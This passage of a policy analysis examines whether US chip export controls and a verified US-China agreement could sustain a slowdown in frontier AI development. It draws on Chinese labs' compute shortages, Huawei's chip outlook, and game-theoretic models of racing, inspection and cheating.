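DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to computing power its biggest constraint, most recently in a December 2025 technical paper that McGuire cites. An executive at a Chinese cloud company, quoted in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), said that getting the restricted American chips would make a "huge, really huge" difference. These statements are fairly credible because they make the companies look weaker to customers and investors, although the companies may also hope to persuade Washington to allow more chip sales.

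Reports of the November rule's effects are more specific. Zhipu planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but missed the date. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report carried by The Business Times, cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the rule could push the launch into the first quarter of 2027 or later. But one of them blamed the delay so far partly on American safeguards against distillation. The rule can hardly have caused much of the original delay, because it had only just taken effect and data centres could keep serving existing customers while they applied for licences.

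Moonshot depends more on foreign data centres. According to an anonymous insider, it expects the time between major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 months or longer if it loses all access to them, and its next flagship could slip to the middle of 2027. If each release still brought the same improvement, Moonshot would progress at half its former speed, and American labs could also slow to half speed without letting it catch up. But this forecast is for the worst case. Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, and a longer wait might produce a bigger improvement.

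Other labs would lose less. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Lin, said Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres, while other Chinese developers train on a mixture of Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Chip shortages also push labs to build more efficient models. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says can match models three or four times as large.

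### Where Nvidia's customers went

Nvidia earned 20% to 25% of its revenue in China before the controls. Dossier's *How The Biden Administration Built China's AI Industry* notes that Nvidia, in its latest annual filing, called itself "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre chips there. The newsletter, which blames the controls for building up Chinese AI, cites analysts who expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market to fall to 8% or less, down from an earlier 66%. Huawei almost doubled its AI chip production between 2025 and 2026, and its head, Eric Xu, says its chips now outsell Nvidia's in China.

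This is large-scale displacement, and the H20 ban seems to have caused some of it. ServerNews reports that the ban alarmed Beijing, which began pushing companies towards Chinese chips while Nvidia was still waiting for permission to sell the H200. Xu admits that Huawei's chips are less powerful but says that customers can count on getting them. Nvidia cannot say the same when its government bans a product, permits it and might ban it again. The reversals may have given Beijing more reason to favour Huawei than a steady policy, strict or loose, would have.

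State investment is weaker evidence for displacement, because the Chinese government would probably have kept spending heavily on chips without the controls. Anthropic points out that Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before them. The government may have become more determined since the controls began. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, has said he leads a network of more than 2,000 companies that aims to make China over 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*.

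Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants to sell China more chips so that its developers keep using American technology. Otherwise, the argument goes, the money Nvidia loses will pay for better Chinese chips. The brokerage Bernstein expects Chinese companies' domestic AI chip sales to grow from $16 billion in 2025 to $82 billion in 2028, according to a post by gotodistance in the forum thread *Chinese semiconductor thread II*.

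But in the short run, Huawei can't turn much of that money into extra chips, because it can't get enough memory. Xu concedes that Huawei can't even meet demand at home. In September it was quoting more than $37,000 for its new Ascend 950DT, 20% to 50% more than two months before, and China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026) attributes the rise to the cost of memory. Nvidia also has other buyers for the chips it can't sell in China, whereas American satellite makers had no other customers waiting when they lost foreign orders. The Institute for Progress warns that if supply is tight, making older chips for China would take memory and factory capacity away from newer ones for the United States and its allies.

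Both sides of this argument have money at stake. Nvidia would profit from Chinese sales. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs that the controls hold back, and it buys large amounts of computing power. Its head of national security urged the government, in testimony to a Senate subcommittee, to block H200 sales and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment (Chhabra, 2025, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*). Trump approved the sales six days later. Huawei benefits when customers think its chips are good enough, which is a reason to discount Xu's boasts but not his admission that Huawei can't make enough of them.

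### DeepSeek and Huawei's software

Nvidia's most lasting advantage in China may be CUDA, the software that most AI developers use to program its chips. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia's chips.

DeepSeek has since moved much closer to Huawei. Its engineers worked with Huawei before the launch of DeepSeek V4 and reportedly did not give Nvidia the same early access. Tom's Hardware reports that DeepSeek is moving its code from Nvidia's CUDA to Huawei's CANN. In late November, DeepSeek released software that helps models run on Huawei's Ascend 950DT, according to Inc. Russia.

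But running a model is easier than training one. Chinese chips are only beginning to be used for training, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*. In May, Anthropic cited US government and media reports that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on banned American chips.

Epoch AI describes how the controls could help Huawei improve its software. The controls push demanding customers onto Huawei's chips, and those customers find faults in the software and help fix them. Better software then attracts more customers, who find more faults. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way by working with leading American labs. If H200s had been plentiful in China, DeepSeek would have had less reason to do this work for Huawei. Better software would get more out of each Huawei chip but would not supply the missing memory.

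### Scarcity now and self-sufficiency later

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Lin that he expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen in the near term, but China's AI industry to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions over time. Triolo called 2027 a critical year because it should show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs.

Published forecasts differ on when self-sufficiency will come:

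- Bernstein expects shortages in 2026 and 2027, but thinks Chinese companies will be able to supply $91 billion of AI chips in 2028, slightly more than the $88 billion it expects Chinese customers to want.
- Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. On optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories, Huawei could make the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, which is still only 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.
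- AI Futures Project, in an older forecast, thought China might make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if the United States enforced its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if it enforced them well and extended them to key equipment and components.

Bernstein and Epoch AI disagree less than they seem to. Bernstein's figures are in dollars, and a dollar buys much less computing power from Huawei than from Nvidia. At the September price, Huawei's Ascend 950DT does less than a sixth as many calculations per dollar as Nvidia's B300, which Epoch AI prices at about $40,000. China could therefore satisfy every customer who can pay and still have far less computing power than the United States. By Bernstein's measure, China might stop needing American chips in 2028, but its labs could still be behind in computing power.

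Smuggling would not change Epoch AI's conclusion for 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM as Chinese factories supplied, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. The outlook after 2028 is less clear. Huawei plans to stack logic dies, which would pack in more transistors without better lithography machines. The first AI chip made this way is due in 2030, and China can still import most of the tools for joining the dies. But a fault in either die ruins the whole stack, which makes the yield problem worse.

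### How long a slowdown could rely on the controls

On these forecasts, the United States could count on a large advantage in computing power until the end of 2028 and probably until 2030, but the early 2030s are much less certain. A slowdown of one or two years that began in 2027 would end before 2030. If American labs stopped completely until 2030, they could still lose their lead, because the controls slow Chinese labs but do not stop them.

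The forecasts also assume that American purchases keep growing. If a law held those purchases at their 2026 level, Epoch AI's optimistic case would put Huawei's 2030 output at between half and three-quarters of what Nvidia is shipping this year. A cap on research use alone, like the one Parrack considers, would avoid this problem.

American sales policy could end the US advantage in computing power much sooner than Chinese factories could. McGuire calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in a year than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Progress estimated that unrestricted H200 exports would cut the American advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. That would shorten the lead based on computing power from 13 months to between one and nine, using the same conversion applied earlier to a 16-fold advantage. Washington has already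 approved H200 sales. They remain low partly because of Beijing, which could allow more if an American slowdown gave China a chance to catch up.

A slowdown might also make the controls harder to keep. Nvidia can now sell nearly everything it makes to American customers, so the controls cost it little. If a limit on research led American labs to buy fewer chips, Nvidia would have chips to spare and a stronger reason to lobby for selling them to China. A government that wanted to slow American labs while preserving their lead would have to resist that pressure throughout the slowdown.

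## Why a pause is hard to enforce between countries

Export controls might protect the American lead for a few years, but a longer slowdown would probably need an agreement with China. Such an agreement would last only if each government preferred keeping it to breaking it and could find out in time if the other broke it.

### What each side would do under Plan A

The AI Futures Project published the most detailed proposal, Plan A, in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios that development would take perhaps a decade instead of a year (*First look*, 2026).

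The two governments agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and resume in 2040. Their main obligations are these:

- **Declare.** Each country lists its computing infrastructure. Data centres are hard to hide and chipmakers keep customer records, so the project estimates that inspectors could locate 98.5% of existing chips.
- **Inspect.** Both countries move their chips to licensed data centres that the other side can audit. Auditors in the chip factories check that new chips go there too.
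- **Stop.** At first, all new training runs stop, according to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, probably with checks that data centres are only running existing models. Companies later resume training in audited data centres, below a limit on capabilities that both governments raise at the same rate.

Plan A also prepares for the agreement to collapse. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes kill switches that would let each country disable the chips its rival had added since the deal. Another option is to build new data centres in third countries, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, so that a rival could destroy them without starting a world war. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same interview, estimate that the first monitoring hardware would cost under $10 billion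 and that each new data centre would cost an extra 0.1% to 1%.

The remaining 1.5% of chips could support a secret project. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who wrote some of the scenario, reports an estimate that such a project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But *Additional research for Plan A* says that the Plan A team had differing intuitions about secret projects and remains substantially uncertain. Better algorithms could also make a few chips far more dangerous. If a university's computers could train a dangerous model, inspecting large data centres would no longer be enough.

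Alexander calls the deal "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each government would still have to trust the other's first declaration, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors, and hope that its rival did not use inspections to spy. He adds that, by the project's own assessment, core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. This unfinished work is a strong objection to signing such a deal now, but a weaker one to signing it in 2029, since Alexander thinks the technology would take one or two years to prepare.

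Data centres are at least easier to inspect than many other systems that use AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices that use AI, such as weapons.

### The incentive to race

Even perfect inspections would not make a government want to stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, describe the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each make the best choice for themselves and both end up worse off. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches the best humans at every mental task. In this version of their table, the first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one:

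| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| US races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States whatever China does, and China faces the same choice. So both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. Nobody has measured these payoffs, so only their order matters.

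Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this table makes racing look too attractive, and they change it in three steps:

| Assumption added | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race risks disaster for both | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation is worth more | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects the danger that hurried development leads to loss of control, misuse or a preventive war. It makes a race worse for both countries, but racing is still each one's best choice, by 4 to 3 if the rival holds back and by 1 to 0 if the rival races. Danger alone would change that choice only if a race were worse than letting the rival win. Each country would then do best to hold back if its rival raced, but would still be tempted to race if it expected the rival to hold back. The two philosophers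 mention that a race might be this bad but leave the possibility out of their tables.

Winning is worth less if the leader cannot dominate everyone else. A rival might steal the leader's models, sabotage its data centres, or be so close behind that the lead gives little military advantage. Racing while the rival holds back is then no better than cooperating. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in their table, racing is as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races, so a cautious government would still race.

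If cooperation also reduces the risk of war and helps both countries make AI safe, holding back becomes the best reply to a rival that holds back, though racing is still the best reply to one that races. Each government's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do. If we take the numbers literally, the United States should hold back when it thinks the chance that China will do so is above one in three. Inspections could help raise that estimate.

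### When a moratorium would be in each country's interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) calculates how bad losing control of superintelligence would have to be for two self-interested countries to prefer a moratorium. Dung is a co-author, and two other co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium.

In their model, each country either races or pauses. A safe victory is worth 1, and a country that loses to a safe winner gets 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. W is 0 if the loser shares fully in the benefits and 1 if the winner takes everything. Racing makes a country more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control, which harms both countries by C. A winner that paused has no such risk.

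A country should pause alongside a pausing rival if C is at least

[W/(1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

It should pause even if its rival races when C is at least

[sW/(1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

Here s, the chance that a racing winner stays in control, is 0.85, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both follow the same policy. The speed advantage of racing, B, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ measures uncertainty about how to build superintelligence.

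The formulas give the outcomes below for a winner-takes-all contest with little uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1). The paper's name for each outcome is in brackets.

| Rivals | Cost of losing control (C) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched | Below 1.6 | Both race (Preemption) |
| Evenly matched | 1.6 to 8.9 | Each pauses only if it expects the other to (Trust) |
| Evenly matched | Above 8.9 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |
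| Leader has an 88% chance at equal effort | Below 1.4 | Both race (Preemption) |
| Leader has an 88% chance at equal effort | 1.4 to 3.6 | The leader pauses and the follower races (Subversion) |
| Leader has an 88% chance at equal effort | Above 3.6 | Both pause (Safe Harmony) |

A moratorium therefore requires that governments fear losing control much more than they value winning, that the winner's advantage is limited, or that nobody is sure how to win. Between equals, reducing the winner's advantage (W) to 0.7 or doubling the uncertainty (σ) to 0.2 roughly halves the harm from losing control at which a joint pause makes sense, from 1.6 to about 0.8.

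Opponents of an American pause fear subversion, in which the cautious leader stops and the follower races. In this example, subversion occurs only when the danger is moderate. Anyone who thinks that losing control could mean human extinction would put C far above 3.6, where the follower has no reason to race either.

However, governments act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is growing, citing American opinion polls, statements by researchers, and the safety institutes that governments founded in 2023 and 2024. This is weak evidence of how Chinese leaders or President Trump weigh the risk.

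The model's pause is also milder than a real moratorium, because a country that pauses can still win. In the example with a strong leader, the leader would win about 62% of the time even if it paused and the follower raced. The results therefore apply better to a choice between careful and hasty development than to a complete stop. The model also assumes that each country chooses only once, so neither can agree to a pause and cheat later.

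### How growing compute shortens the warning time

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) extends the economist's model of competing labs to two countries to study cheating. In the model, the follower starts six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from ideas that spread from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it has less and less left to copy. That is close to the 13 months implied by the Institute for Progress's figures.

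Suppose both countries stop developing stronger models but keep adding chips, so that their compute doubles every six months. The gap between their best models stays the same while the pause holds. But the longer the follower waits before breaking the agreement, the more compute it has, and the less time it then needs to reach the leader's level.

| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Discoveries per month needed to deter it |
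|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

If inspectors took ten months to discover a violation, they would catch it in time at the start of the pause but too late a year on. Slow detection is a realistic worry, since Western governments took 17 years to learn the scale of the Soviet Union's germ-weapons programme after it signed the ban on such weapons.

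Gan uses this shrinking window to calculate how long an agreement could last. In the example, each country gets a payoff of 2.5 if the pause holds, a country that breaks it without a response from the other gets 3.2, and an open race yields 1.0.

1. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, its rival restarts and the cheat gets 1.0. If not, it gets 3.2. With a probability p of discovery, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average.
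2. Cheating stops being attractive when this falls to 2.5, which happens at a p of about 32%.
3. With 12 months to catch the cheat, inspectors can reach 32% with a discovery rate of 0.032 a month, or one every 31 months. A shorter window requires a higher rate.
4. Monitoring costs each country 27 times the discovery rate. A pause is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or 0.056.
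5. That rate deters cheating only while the window is at least 6.9 months. The window falls below this after 18.9 months, and the agreement can then no longer support itself.

Halving the cost of monitoring would extend the agreement to 31.8 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. If the leader needed two months to restart its programme, cooperation would last only 10.9 months. If both countries also did the same safety research and let inspectors verify it, cooperation would last 25.5 months, because the pause would be worth more to them.

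Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure is not a sound basis for planning a treaty. The calculation also uses a low standard, since a breakout would still succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that chance to 10% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, far more than either country would pay for in the example. However, a breakout might not change which country finishes first. In one simulation, the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and overtakes the leader, which waits out the full pause. The leader then restarts and still reaches the final milestone first because its own research is much faster.

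Plan A's pause would last five years, much longer than any of these agreements. But in Gan's analysis the cheat secretly runs its entire normal programme, while in Alexander's account it has only 1.5% of its country's chips. Hiding a whole national programme from inspectors would be much harder, so Plan A could have considerably more time if its inspections worked. Joint control of chip production could also slow the growth in compute that shortens the window.

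Plan A has a disadvantage too. It would bring the two countries level, so any secret progress would immediately give a country that cheated the lead. Gan finds that an agreement between equals could last 12.4 months if one side needed a 12-month lead to dominate the other. If a six-month lead were enough, the agreement could not begin at the baseline monitoring cost.

### Hidden models and the temptation to cheat

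Inspectors also have to see new capabilities soon after they appear. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can develop AI at any speed up to a maximum while safety research advances more slowly. If AI gets ahead of safety, a disaster may end both companies' profits. The economists think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

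If both companies keep pace with safety research, they avoid this danger. But if each sees the other's new models only after a delay of L months, a company that secretly develops at full speed gains a lead of L(1 − g), where g is the speed of safety research as a share of the maximum development speed. If g is one half and the delay is six months, that company gains the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. A delay of a year would double that lead.

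A longer delay therefore makes cheating more attractive, but how much this matters depends on how likely disaster is. If disaster is unlikely enough, the companies race even with a short delay. If it is likely enough, they can sustain restraint however long the delay. In between, restraint can last only if the delay is below a certain limit.

Delaying the release of American models to protect the lead would hide American progress from Beijing, which would make an agreement harder to sustain. An agreement would need inspectors who can see unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, which Amodei's plan already requires for domestic reasons. Persuading American companies to admit evaluators who report to Beijing would be much harder.

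### An experiment on falling behind

Real people may not behave like the players in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 people recruited online each played a company racing against one other to develop a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

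The company that was ahead at the end won a prize, but it could lose everything it had earned if it had made unsafe choices. The maximum chance of this loss was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's own risk rose with their share of unsafe choices. A player in the 60% group who chose unsafe development half the time would face a 30% risk of losing everything if they won.

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. A player's general attitude to risk did not predict unsafe choices either. When they then looked for other patterns, the clearest was that players copied each other. When a player had just chosen safely and was level in the race, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the player's odds of choosing unsafely in the next round by more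 than 80%.

Players who were behind also chose unsafe development more often, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This result was barely significant (p = 0.048) and was not significant in an analysis that left out players' first choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafe development against a safe rival, the estimate was that being further ahead increased the odds of an unsafe choice.

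The game differs from a race between states. An unsafe choice endangered only the player who made it, and two unsafe players earned twice as much per round as two safe ones. Players saw every move their rival made, and they could not negotiate an agreement. The experiment gives some reason to think that one side's recklessness provokes the other's, but it is very weak evidence of how a government with advisers, spies and years to decide would act. If followers do take more risks, Amodei's plan to widen the American lead could make Chinese developers less careful.

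### Whether pausing first would help

Lifland wants the United States to pause before it negotiates, to "signal seriousness to China". This might work because, according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a country that races makes its rival think that it must race too and that neither side will ever agree to stop. In 2025 they argued that no real race to AGI had begun, partly because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, so by racing, the United States might cause the Chinese programme it was trying to beat.

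In one case in Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader slows down and lets its rival catch up. Both gain if the rival then slows down too, but if it keeps racing, the leader ends up with about 1.5% less than it would have earned by racing from the start. When the danger is high enough, a brief slowdown benefits the leader even if the rival never slows down. The economists chose these figures for illustration, but the example shows that slowing down as a signal to a rival need not be ruinous, even if the rival ignores it.

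Pausing first could weaken the United States' bargaining power with China. Alexander thinks Beijing would accept Plan A partly because China is losing and an enforced tie would be an improvement. If American labs stopped first, China would get closer to a tie every month without signing anything. A smaller gap would also give the United States less time to respond if China cheated on a later agreement. In Gan's model, halving the flow of ideas to the follower extends the catch-up time from 12 months to almost 15, which supports Amodei's preference for widening the lead before negotiating.

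But a wider lead could also make China less willing to keep an agreement. In Gan's example, cooperation would last 18.9 months if the leader expected to win half of the control in an open race, but 10.8 months if it expected to win 55%, because the follower would gain less from a pause and be more tempted to cheat. The pause in that example preserves the leader's advantage, while Plan A would remove it. A larger American lead might make China more interested in a deal that removes the lead and more opposed to one that preserves it. Amodei's approach would work best if Washington were willing to give up much of the lead in the final agreement, which supporters of the approach may not accept.

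Lifland's plan has a different weakness. His threat to resume development if talks failed would put pressure on China only if its leaders believed it. In a version of Gan's model where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the side that is ahead would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the other side cheating. In the model, the threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research has made a race less dangerous. A government that paused because it thought racing was very likely to end in catastrophe would have trouble convincing China that it was ready to race again.

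A short pause with a fixed end date would reduce both problems. American labs would lose only part of their lead, and the government would not have to threaten to restart, because it would already have announced the date. In Gan's simulations, a 12-month pause by the leader alone lowers the risk of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, almost as much as a 12-month pause by both countries, which lowers it to 27%. The leader could not safely keep pausing alone after that, but two countries pausing together could, and their risk would be 7% after 24 months.

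These low figures assume that the danger ends once one country safely completes its development. If the other keeps going, the risk after a two-year joint pause is 79%. Gan also finds that some rules can backfire when only the leader adopts them. A lag before new models can assist research, similar to Amodei's waiting period, lowers the leader's risk from 75% to 68% but raises the world's from 80% to 87%. The lag slows the leader late in development, when AI is most dangerous, and lets the less careful follower catch up.

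These models can't show whether China would respond to an American pause, because they assume the follower's preferences. After Nixon renounced biological weapons, countries agreed to a treaty banning them, but the Soviet Union broke it. A pause could make an agreement on AI easier to reach, but countries would still need inspections to make it safe for them to comply.

### What the two governments have agreed

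The two countries are still far from such an agreement. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments began to set up a hotline for AI incidents, which could help keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack and give officials some practice in sharing bad news. But the hotline relies on each government to report its own incidents. Neither step limits the training of models or lets inspectors into a data centre.

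IFP recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways to verify them. Neither government would have to slow its labs during this work. If they later wanted a pause, they could save much of the year or two that Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take.
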